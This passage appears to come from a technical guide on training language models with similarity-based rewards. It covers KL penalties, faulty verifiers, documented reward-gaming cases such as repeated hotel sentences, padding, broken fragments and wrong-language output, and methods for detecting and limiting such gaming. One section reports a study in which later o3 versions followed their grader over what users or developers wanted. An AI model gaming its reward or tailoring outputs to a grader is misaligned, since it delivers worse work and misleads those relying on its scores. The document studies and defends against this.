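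The penalty does little to prevent a vague compromise at any coefficient that still allows learning. V is ordinary, fluent text that the starting model may already write often, so the penalty for writing it is small. V's expected score is 0.12 higher than A's, so with β at 0.05 its odds relative to A rise by a factor of about 11. Raising β to 0.5 would reduce the factor to 1.3, but it would also reduce the effect of every real improvement of the same size.

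Against strange text the penalty has a better case. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on quality, though for a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence. For text, this is the average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1 over the policy's outputs. If c is the correlation between score and quality under the starting model,

gain in quality ≥ (1/c) · ( gain in score − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) )

with both gains in standard deviations under the starting model. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the score has risen by 1. If χ² is 1, quality has risen by at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, the bound is −1, so quality may have fallen.

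The χ² divergence rises much more than the KL divergence when training makes rare text more likely. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 999 to the average for χ², but log 1,000, or 6.9, to the average for KL. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test on a language model, the starting model had a true reward of 16.37, as measured by a larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered the reward to 9.16. Training with the best coefficient for each penalty raised it to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so having a well-chosen penalty mattered far more than its type.

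In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

GRPO complicates the calculation because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy writes only two summaries of a complaint, the higher-scoring one with probability p, and their rewards differ by g. In a large group, the standard deviation is g · √(p(1 − p)). After division, the gap is

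1 / √( p(1 − p) )

which is at least 2, and g has disappeared. Wherever this push and the penalty balance, the odds have grown by a factor of at least e^(2/β). With β at 0.05, that is e⁴⁰, for a gap of 0.05 and a gap of 0.0005 alike. So the table above does not apply to standard GRPO, and a coefficient that looks cautious may restrain very little. Real groups are small and training runs end, so a policy may never get that far. Turning off the division makes the table a useful guide again, which matters when choosing the coefficient, a step covered later.

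### When training tolerates a faulty reward

Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about how much an imperfect reward matters. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a checker that accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of outputs the checker accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward improves and the correct share falls from 0.42 to 0.385. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

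p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

They identify two forces that change q. The first is that accepted errors earn rewards, which makes similar errors more likely. This force grows with q. The second depends on what the model learns from its correct outputs. If the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs, q rises further. If those changes work against accepted errors, q can fall.

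In simple simulations, the outcome depended on the starting value of q. When q started at 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. When it started at 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and at 0.5 correctness declined throughout.

They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

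Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect this. The record contains prompts, outputs and the checker's verdicts, and it would look the same whether the accepted outputs were right or wrong. Outside information helped. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

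*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports more reassuring results from training models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. The training used GRPO with no effective KL penalty, and three strong judges scored the trained models. Gemma 4 26B, the best-value judge for training, produced policies that averaged one point out of 100 below those from the best judge in each comparison. Grading with it cost about 1% of what grading with the strong judges would have cost. Policies trained with an even cheaper judge averaged about three points below the best.

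In one failure, a weak judge left the smallest policy scoring well below where it started. The most informative failure came when Qwen3 8B judged a policy that had started as the same model. On the hard medical questions, Qwen3 8B agreed with the strong judges about as well as Gemma did, with an F1 of about 0.76 for each. Yet training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B produced one that scored below the untrained model. A builder therefore cannot tell from overall agreement whether a judge is safe to train on.

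The two papers are compatible once we consider what kind of errors the reward makes. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time. Correct outputs then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours correct outputs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites an earlier experiment on programming tasks in which random errors at rates up to 20% lowered performance by only about one point. Rubrics also give some protection, because an error on one criterion usually changes only part of the reward.

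Moya and colleagues' checker always gives a copied hint a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, and the model had already learned to copy hints. More samples cannot average out such a consistent error. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* did not test specifically for consistent errors, and its runs were fairly short, at around 100 rounds. The strong judges that scored the policies may also share some of the training judges' biases. The paper's results support using a cheap judge whose errors are scattered, but they do not rule out a policy learning to exploit a consistent error over a longer run.

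A similarity score is closer to Moya and colleagues' checker, because it always gives the same text the same score. If an embedding barely changes when "refuses" becomes "accepts", the score will miss that change in every complaint where it occurs. Similarity scores also break the assumption that every correct output earns full reward. BLEU gives a good paraphrase almost no reward, so training can reduce the share of correct summaries by making good paraphrases rarer. The damage depends on what the starting model already writes. If its summaries are often well worded but get the customer's decision wrong, training can reinforce many high-scoring errors from the first step.

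## Documented ways that models game similarity rewards

A convincing case of reward gaming needs evidence that the score rose while quality fell, and that the new behaviour raised the score. Worse text alone is not enough, because training can also damage a policy without raising its reward. The clearest cases come from translation and summarisation, where researchers could compare the reward with other scores or with human ratings.

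### Covering the label at any length

Recall rewards covering the label and doesn't penalise additions, which is why the padded copy of the dishwasher summary got full marks on ROUGE recall. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit this. Wang and colleagues were training a language model to compare two answers to a request, write a critique and pick the better answer. A model can often guess the right pick, and 20–30% of existing models' critiques were flawed even when the pick was correct. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for similarity to a critique written by a person. A second language model listed the arguments in both critiques and counted the matches.

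Before training, the researchers tested several versions of this score on 49 critiques they had labelled right or wrong. With the strongest scoring model, recall over all the arguments was correct on 46 of the 49, more than any other version. F1 over the same arguments was correct on 42. But when they trained on recall, the policy produced too many critiques. The reward rose and the benchmark results fell, though the paper gives no figures for either. The 49 test critiques came from models not trained on recall, so the test could not show what such training would do.

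Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which penalises unmatched arguments because they lower precision. In longer runs, the policy began to repeat identical critiques, and its outputs became very long. The similarity reward rose while the reward for correct picks fell.

Repetition can raise F1 if the scoring model counts every copy of an argument as a match. Suppose the human critique makes two points, and the policy makes one of them plus a wrong one. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5, which earns nothing because the reward requires a score above 0.5. If the policy makes the correct point three times, precision rises to 3/4 and F1 to 0.6, which earns the full similarity reward. BLEU's clipping rule stops repeated words from raising a score in the same way. Wang and colleagues added a similar safeguard by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. The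 longer runs used a learned predictor of the similarity reward, so the policy may have been exploiting errors in that predictor too.

### Padding as insurance

Partial credit can encourage padding even when the scoring contains no errors. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a program decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending a file to an outside address. A 4-billion-parameter model must name the facts that forced the decision and leave out the rest. A computer can work out every correct answer, so the reward compares sets of facts and needs no judgement about wording.

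Leaving out a small charge for queries, their first reward for a completed answer was

r = 0.15 + 0.25 · recall + 0.15 · precision + 0.25 · sufficient + 0.20 · exact

An answer scores 1 on "sufficient" if the facts it cites are enough to force the decision, and 1 on "exact" if it also cites no unnecessary facts. Within 25 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.012, while the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of unnecessary facts rose from 0.5 to 2.0.

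The revised reward put half the weight on exactness and charged for each surplus fact:

r = 0.10 + 0.10 · recall + 0.15 · precision + 0.15 · sufficient + 0.50 · exact − 0.05 · surplus

The table applies both formulas to a decision whose one correct answer has three facts. It penalises only facts beyond those three.

| Answer | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| The three facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
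| The three facts and two others | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Two of the three facts | 0.47 | 0.32 |

A policy that is unsure of the answer can either give a short answer, which may omit a fact, or add extra facts to avoid omitting one. Under the first reward, the short answer earns the higher average reward only if it is exact at least 51% of the time. Under the revised reward, about 3% is enough. The vague summary in the previous section also hedges against uncertainty, but by leaving out details.

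After training on the revised reward, the policy's average surplus on 64 new cases fell from 1.17 facts to 0.75. Its share of exact answers barely changed, from 53% to 56%. The new formula therefore removed the incentive to pad without making the policy better at finding the answer.

In a second run with the revised reward, which started from a separately trained model, only 6% of answers were exact, and the answers averaged 3.5 surplus facts. The reward also fell, so Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that this policy had lost the method it had learned and was not gaming the reward. Both runs produced padding, so the answers alone would not have distinguished them.

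### Matching words in broken sentences

ROUGE does not check grammar. This does little harm when a supervised model writes the summaries, because its sentences are mostly well formed. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) shows what can happen when the score becomes the reward. A model learned to summarise news articles through supervised training, then trained further with ROUGE-L as its reward. Raters compared the methods on 100 articles without knowing which method had produced each summary, and five people scored each summary from 1 to 10.

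| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L gave the highest ROUGE-L score and by far the least readable summaries. Their most common fault was a series of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a motor-racing report contained the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same report. Such fragments can raise the score because ROUGE counts matching words whether or not they form a sentence. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

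The remedy was to train on both objectives at once:

loss = γ · (reinforcement-learning loss) + (1 − γ) · (supervised loss)

The supervised part discourages fragments, because people seldom end a sentence with "Lewis Hamilton has". Readability recovered completely, and the combined model kept about two fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L. But the raters did not score factual accuracy, and the combined model's summary of the same racing report wrongly described one driver as another's team-mate. A similar error about whether the customer accepts another visit would matter more to the retailer than a broken sentence.

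### A score that agrees with people but fails in training

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) reports that a model trained on SPICE, a score for image captions, wrote long, repetitive captions. For a picture of a fire engine, its caption included "a bus on the street with a bus on the street". SPICE extracts the objects, attributes and relations that a caption mentions and compares them with those in captions that people wrote for the same image. It had seemed a better candidate for a reward than BLEU or ROUGE because it agreed strongly with human ratings of existing captions and they did not.

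Liu and colleagues say a score should be high for captions that people consider good, and only for those captions. SPICE meets the first requirement but not the second. The usual test, correlation with human ratings of existing outputs, may not reveal this failure because nobody has optimised those outputs for the score.

Liu and colleagues fixed the repetition by combining SPICE with CIDEr, a score based on shared n-grams. Raters then judged captions for 492 images and found 38% of the supervised model's captions acceptable. The model trained on SPICE plus CIDEr did significantly better, and it also beat a model trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE by four percentage points, even though the mixture model scored higher on all the standard automatic measures. The raters did not judge the model trained on SPICE alone, so the harm is visible in its captions but was not quantified.

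### One translation for every label

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the most extreme case in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They took translation models that had already been trained with supervision and trained them further on one of several scores, by sampling a set of translations and shifting probability towards the high-scoring ones. Some of these scores, such as BLEURT and COMET, are models trained to predict human ratings of translations. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model gives to a text.

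The table shows how the scores changed for English-to-German translation. Each row gives the result at the point where the score used as the reward was highest. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Reward | Change in the reward | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
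| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled German sentence praising a hotel's location and staff, and another 386 as a version with one different capital letter. BLEURT scored the sentence at 0.87 against the label "123" and at 0.90 against the label "a". The entropy of the model's translations was 6.58 bits, compared with 11.55 for the labels. The translations were about as varied as 96 equally common sentences, while the test had more than 3,000 different labels.

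A model trained on BARTScore to translate from German to English wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. Yan and colleagues also used the recall version of BARTScore and found endings that the model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

The translation data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. The flaw did not appear in translation into English, where training on BLEURT left the other scores stable or improved them, so a builder who tested only that direction would have missed it.

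The researchers kept the version of each model with the highest training score, a common rule that works when the score reflects quality. With BLEURT, this rule selected a model that had stopped translating.

Averaging BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET restored the variety of the translations to the level of the labels. Adding the supervised loss with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 also worked. The hotel sentence scores well on BLEURT alone, so almost any second metric with different flaws would give it a low score. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a flaw that all the metrics share.

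### Text in the wrong language

A score that compares meanings across languages may not reflect which language a text is in. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX, a learned score that runs from −25 to 0, to train language models to translate. They had no labels, so MetricX compared each translation with the original sentence. Comparing an output with a label is a related problem, and an embedding model trained to place translations close together could have the same weakness there.

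In one example of English-to-Chinese translation, MetricX scored a Korean translation at −2.36 and an English rewording at −3.08, both near the top of the scale. In some language pairs, models trained on this score alone repeated the original sentence, because MetricX gives a perfect score to a sentence compared with itself.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in several steps. To penalise missing or invented content, they added an F1 score for how well individual words in the translation match words in the original. But a word copied from the original matches itself very well, so this score encouraged mixed-language text. They also gave the minimum score of −25 to any output in the wrong language, but the program that identified languages was unreliable on mixtures, so they had to add a second program that finds and removes the foreign segments before scoring. With these changes, the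 trained models translated better than a strong earlier model of the same size. They also applied the language check when evaluating the results, because the learned scores used for evaluation can have the same weakness.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that a model meant to translate into Chinese wrote about 70% of its outputs in something other than Chinese after ordinary GRPO training on two rewards at once. A variant of GRPO designed for several rewards reduced this to 5.6%. The paper notes that the reward can also be changed so that a policy can't exploit it. If the retailer's complaints are all in English, a language check takes almost no compute and should rarely reject a good summary.

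### When a second score has the same bias

In several of these cases, another automatic score revealed the problem, but this works only if the second score doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied what they call metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same or a related score both to improve a system and to evaluate it. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, not reinforcement learning, to choose among 20 sampled translations of each sentence, and varied the score that measured similarity.

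These are their results for translation from English to Chinese. MetricX in this table measures errors, so lower is better.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 | 44.5 |
| Similarity on COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 | 40.2 |
| Similarity on BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 | 39.1 |

Each learned score was highest for the translations chosen using that score. MetricX was also higher for both sets of chosen translations than for the ordinary ones, whereas BLEU was clearly lower. The fall in BLEU could be harmless, since a good translation may use different words from the label, so human ratings are better evidence. Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings of other translations and found that COMET overestimated the quality of a system that had used COMET to choose its translations. They warn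 that related scores will also overestimate such a system, because many of them have similar training data.

Language models used as judges had the same problem. Choosing translations with a judge called Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8. The distortion was also uneven across sentences. When translations were chosen using COMET, their COMET scores and a score based on shared characters still changed in the same direction for 63% of them. A minority of sentences caused most of the disagreement, and an average over the whole test set can hide them.

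### The evidence on cosine rewards

The cosine-reward experiments described earlier include no well-measured case of gaming. This is only weak evidence that cosine rewards are safe, because few of those experiments included the measurements that would reveal gaming. In *RLSR*, the largest of them, one model neglected requirements that the cosine barely detects, but nobody showed that this raised its reward.

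Plashchinsky's model for rewriting happy sentences as sad ones looks more suspicious, because it settled on a narrow set of rewrites that may have suited many labels. But we can't tell whether those rewrites were bad without a count of correct outputs. The Tibetan translation model that mixed in Chinese doesn't seem to have been exploiting the embedding, since that should have given it a higher cosine with the labels than the other models had, and its cosine was much lower.

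BERTScore, which matches each word in an output to the most similar word in the label by the cosine of their embeddings, provides some indirect evidence. Yan and colleagues' models did not collapse when trained on it, and the other scores stayed level or rose. But BERTScore peaked after 50 to 300 steps, whereas the model that learned the hotel sentence took 5,750 steps to reach the highest BLEURT score. BERTScore also compares texts word by word, so it may catch broken or repeated text that a single embedding of the whole text would miss.

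### Side effects that resemble gaming

Some odd behaviour after training has little to do with the reward. For example, after training on BLEU, Chang and colleagues' Qwen models often opened their answers with "Certainly!", although the word was rare in the labels. Adding one unmatched word to the front of a 100-word answer lowers the combined n-gram precision by about 1%. If the label is no longer than the answer, BLEU also falls by about 1%. If the label has 120 words, the extra word also reduces the brevity penalty, and BLEU rises by about 0.2%.

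Adding "Certainly!" to an answer that is too short can raise its reward slightly, but any other word would raise it at least as much, and a word from the label would usually raise it more. BLEU therefore doesn't favour this opening over others, which supports Chang and colleagues' suggestion that GRPO amplified an existing habit. GRPO reinforces every token in a high-scoring answer, so it could have this effect if the better answers in a group happened to begin with "Certainly!". Deleting the openings from a sample of answers and scoring them again would show whether the openings affect the reward.

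Even when the rewarded score improves, the reward may not be the cause. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English translation model with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, BLEU rose to 30.72.

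Their explanation is that training concentrated probability on tokens that were already likely. The algorithm can reinforce only the tokens it samples, and it mostly samples the most likely ones. When every reward is positive, those tokens can become more probable even if better ones exist. In simulations, the correct token became the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. In the real model, about half of the correct tokens that were not ranked first were ranked fourth or lower.

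Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the conclusion that the reward hardly matters. They tested one model on the kind of text it had learned from and another on an unfamiliar kind. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Training | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.1 | 20.4 |
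| Constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| BLEU reward, one sample per sentence | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| BLEU reward, minus the average of past rewards | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| Supervised training on the labels | not tested | 29.4 |

The constant reward did not help in either test. The BLEU reward helped little on familiar text, where the model had little left to learn, but a great deal on unfamiliar text. This suggests that Choshen and colleagues' result applies mainly to models that have already learned most of what they can from the labels. Even on unfamiliar text, supervised training on the labels produced the highest BLEU.

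GRPO avoids part of the problem because it subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. A constant reward gives every output an advantage of zero, so the model does not change. A constant reward is therefore useless as a control for GRPO, and experiments need a random reward instead, like the one in Chang and colleagues' comparison.

### Does gaming one score teach a model to seek reward in general?

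Each failure above is specific to one score. The hotel sentence, for example, exploits BLEURT but would gain the model nothing under BLEU. A more general failure would be a model that learns to infer whatever its scorer rewards and produce it, even when its users want something else.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. A habit tied to one particular score would not easily explain this trend, because the researchers had only just taught the models what the grader would reward.

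The experiment followed o3 through its own training, and nobody has run the same test on the policies described in this section, so it does not show that gaming a similarity score causes this tendency. Yan and colleagues' translation model could learn its hotel sentence without any concept of a scorer, because training made a high-scoring sentence more probable. A large general-purpose model, however, may be able to infer how its outputs earn reward. If the retailer fine-tunes such a model to write summaries and also uses it for other work, checking only the summaries would not reveal whether the model has become more likely to tailor its outputs to a grader in that other work.

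## Testing the reward, monitoring training and limiting gaming

Researchers discovered most of the exploits in the previous section only after training had degraded a policy. A builder can catch some exploits earlier by scoring deliberately flawed outputs before training, and can limit the damage from others by having people rate outputs during training. Suppose the retailer has fine-tuned a model on its staff's summaries and plans to train it further with GRPO, using each summary's cosine similarity with the label as the reward. The figures for its tests and training run are illustrative.

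### A probe set

The retailer sets aside 100 complaints that it will never use in training. It prepares five test summaries of each complaint and scores them against the label. A language model can write most of the summaries, as long as staff check them. The table shows the scores for the dishwasher complaint and the average rating that five members of staff gave each summary on a scale from 1 to 5.

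| Test summary | Cosine with the label | Staff rating |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (same facts, other words) | 0.86 | 4.6 |
| Padded copy (label plus a sentence without facts) | 0.93 | 3.8 |
| Generic summary (fits almost any complaint) | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| Negated copy ("accepts" instead of "refuses") | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Label of a different complaint | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The cosine gives low scores to the generic summary and the wrong label, but it ranks the most harmful copy first and the best summary third. The negated copy scores higher than the paraphrase on 91 of the 100 complaints. This count is more informative than the average scores because GRPO compares only summaries of the same complaint.

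He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested established scores in a similar way. They put synthetic errors into texts and checked whether each score fell enough to match the damage. BERTScore was unreliable on summaries that broke off early, and MAUVE, a score for open-ended text, missed errors at the beginning or in the middle. The retailer should therefore add a copy of each label, cut off before the refund, and vary where in the summary it reverses a fact.

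Staff also need to judge real outputs, because a policy's own mistakes are often subtler than deliberate ones. They compare 200 pairs of summaries that the fine-tuned model wrote for the same complaints, and the summary they prefer has the higher cosine in 58% of pairs. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the cosine is only slightly better than a coin toss. OpenAI recommends a similar check for judges, whose scores should put three answers in the same order as experts do. The builder should also add each newly discovered failure to the test set.

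### Differences larger than noise

The cosine gives the same text the same score every time, so the noise in the reward comes from differences in wording. To measure it, staff reword 30 summaries five times each without changing any facts. The scores of the rewordings have a standard deviation of 0.012, compared with 0.030 for eight summaries that the policy samples for one complaint. The square of the ratio is 0.16, so about 16% of the variance within a group is due to wording alone.

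That is acceptable at the start. But if the spread within a group later falls to 0.015, the share due to wording rises to 64%, so the retailer should repeat the measurement during the run. A builder who uses a judge should also send it the same summary several times, because its verdicts can vary.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models with harmless changes to the user's request, such as extra spaces around punctuation, typing errors or a random web link. Similar changes are easy to make to summaries and can be tested alongside the rewordings. If a few extra spaces change the cosine by as much as a missing fact does, the reward is not ready to be used in training.

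Some scores differ too little even when the outputs differ a lot. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that an edit-distance score can exceed 0.9 whether a text has one mistake or ten. They stretch each criterion's scores within a group of outputs before adding the criteria together. A threshold prevents the best output from getting full credit when every output in the group fails. Stretching enlarges noise by the same factor as real differences, so it only makes sense for a score that has passed the test with rewordings.

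### Repairing the reward with a gate

Giving similarity less weight would not repair the retailer's reward, because the negated copy would still score higher than the paraphrase. A more reliable repair is a *gate*, a condition that an output must meet before similarity earns anything:

r = g · (s − 0.02 · w)

Here s is the cosine, and g is 1 if every key fact matches the label and 0 otherwise. The last term charges for length, where w is the number of words beyond a free allowance of five more than the label. The retailer chooses three key facts: the delivery date, what the customer wants, and whether she accepts another visit. It computes g in three steps:

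1. Before training, a language model enters each label's key facts in a short form, and staff check a sample of the forms.
2. During training, a language model fills in the same form from the policy's summary, without access to the label.
3. A program compares the two forms.

| Test summary | Cosine alone | With the gate | With the gate and length charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
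| Padded copy | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Generic summary | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated copy | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Label of a different complaint | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

With the gate alone, the padded copy scores highest. It has 25 words and the label has 15, so the length penalty applies to five words and lowers its score by 0.10. In a GRPO group of the paraphrase, the padded copy and the negated copy, the full repair changes the advantages from −1.38, 0.43 and 0.95 to 0.74, 0.67 and −1.41. The repaired reward also matches staff judgements on 74% of the 200 pairs. The retailer should confirm this figure on new pairs, because it designed the repair after seeing these.

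Hiding the label in step 2 prevents the model that fills in the form from copying the right answer into it. To measure how much this matters on questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues built 1,000 deliberately bad responses and counted how often their scoring model credited a criterion that the response did not meet. The table shows the percentages for three of the four kinds of bad response.

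| Scoring method | Accuracy on normal responses | Wrongly credited: no final answer | Wrongly credited: plausible but wrong | Wrongly credited: written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label hidden, program compares | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Label visible, program compares | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program, model decides | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The three methods perform almost equally on normal responses, though the one without a program looks best. They differ clearly only on bad responses. Even the best method credited 18% of the adversarial cases, so a gate makes gaming harder but does not rule it out.

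### The evidence for gates

With a gate, unlike a weighted sum, a high score on one part cannot make up for failure on another. *StructReward* (2026) uses a gate in its reward for visual reasoning. An output earns 0.10 for the right format and 0.25 for the right final answer. Matching the steps in the label earns up to about 0.86 more, but only if the final answer is right. A correctly formatted output with perfect steps but a wrong answer therefore gets 0.10, while one with the right answer but no matching steps gets 0.35.

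*H²R* (2026) tested the effect of removing such a gate by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with extra reward for good intermediate steps. Accuracy was 45.65% when only correct answers could earn the extra reward, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong answers with high step scores was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2%, respectively. The 0% may result from the gate itself, which gives wrong answers no credit for steps, so the accuracy figures are the better evidence.

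The condition can also be simpler than a fact, such as whether a file is valid. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents, and a language model scored their text against a rubric. The agent could earn partial credit by saving plain text with a Word extension, which does not produce a valid Word document. Without a validity check, the training reward collapsed after step 40. When every invalid file received zero, the reward kept rising steadily.

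*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training an agent, recommends giving extra rewards only to correct outputs instead of adjusting the rewards' weights once gaming appears. It also warns that such a gate can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If 20% of the retailer's sampled summaries pass, about 17% of groups of eight will contain no passing summary and produce no update. If only 5% pass, the figure is 66%. The remedies are to start with supervised fine-tuning, give partial credit or begin with easier inputs. The retailer has already fine-tuned its model, so many of its summaries should pass.

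Every added fact also makes the gate less reliable. If the form is wrong about each fact 3% of the time, a gate with three facts rejects about 9% of correct summaries, and a gate with ten rejects about 26%. Less important facts therefore belong in a rubric that gives partial credit. This also follows OpenAI's advice that scores should rise smoothly as answers improve, at least among the summaries that pass.

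OpenAI also warns against datasets in which one label is much more common than the others. If 85% of customers refuse another visit, a policy that always writes "refuses" will get that fact right 85% of the time. The retailer should give extra weight in training to complaints from customers who accept, and report the gate's results for the two groups separately.

### Monitoring a training run

Passing the probe set only shows that the reward handles flaws the builder thought of. During the run, the retailer needs at least one measure whose errors are unlikely to match those of the reward. It uses a rubric and a judge from a different developer to measure how many of the label's facts each summary covers. A second embedding model would be a poor choice because it could easily miss the same details as the reward.

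Staff also rate summaries of the same 100 complaints from every third *checkpoint*, or saved version of the policy. They see the summaries of one complaint together in random order, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. The retailer includes summaries from the starting model to test whether reinforcement learning has improved on it.

The last two columns of the table track length and diversity. A *stock sentence* is one that appears, with only small changes, in more than 5% of the policy's summaries.

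| Step | Reward | Staff rating | Label's facts covered | Median length | Summaries with a stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 3.1 | 68% | 15 words | 9% |
| 300 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 77% | 16 words | 11% |
| 600 | 0.78 | 3.7 | 80% | 18 words | 14% |
| 900 | 0.84 | 3.2 | 72% | 20 words | 38% |

The reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would keep the last checkpoint. Up to step 600, the other measures are consistent with it. Between steps 600 and 900, the ratings and the coverage of facts fall, while stock sentences become more common. The median length has also reached the limit of the free allowance, given that the median label has 15 words. When many outputs are exactly at a limit in the reward, the policy has probably adapted to that limit.

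OpenAI's test for grader hacking makes the same comparison, since a model that has learned to exploit its grader will score highly with the grader but poorly with human experts. The retailer's last checkpoint fails this test, but the test does not identify the exploit, so staff have to read the summaries. They find the sentence "Customer reports repeated failed visits" even in summaries of complaints that mention no visits. That sentence is common in the retailer's case files, so it could raise the cosine similarity with many labels, and the gate does not check it.

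To confirm this, the retailer deletes the sentence from 50 summaries and scores them again. The average reward falls from 0.84 to 0.79, but the staff's rating rises from 3.2 to 3.6, which shows that the sentence raises the reward while making the summaries worse.

Length alone does not show whether a policy is padding its output. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy whose reward favoured at least three lines of reasoning, which could encourage padding. On 1,319 mathematics problems, the policy wrote an average of 6.1 lines. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). This is evidence against simple padding, though subtler exploits remain possible, according to the paper. The retailer can similarly check whether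 the longer summaries contain more facts from the complaint.

Either a fall or a rise in output diversity can also signal a problem. Entropy falls when a policy settles on one stock output. In the experiment with invalid Word files, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed, which suggests that the policy had lost a stable way of doing the task. It also helps to count repeated word sequences within each summary, because a policy can repeat itself in a different way in every output.

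### Choosing the checkpoint

The retailer should keep the checkpoint from step 600, which has the highest staff rating and the best coverage of facts. If the difference between two checkpoints' ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point across complaints, the average difference over 100 complaints has a standard error of 0.1. The drop from 3.7 to 3.2 is therefore clear, but the rise from 3.6 to 3.7 could be chance. A retailer that also uses the model for other work could take the checkpoint from step 300, because less training means less chance of losing older abilities.

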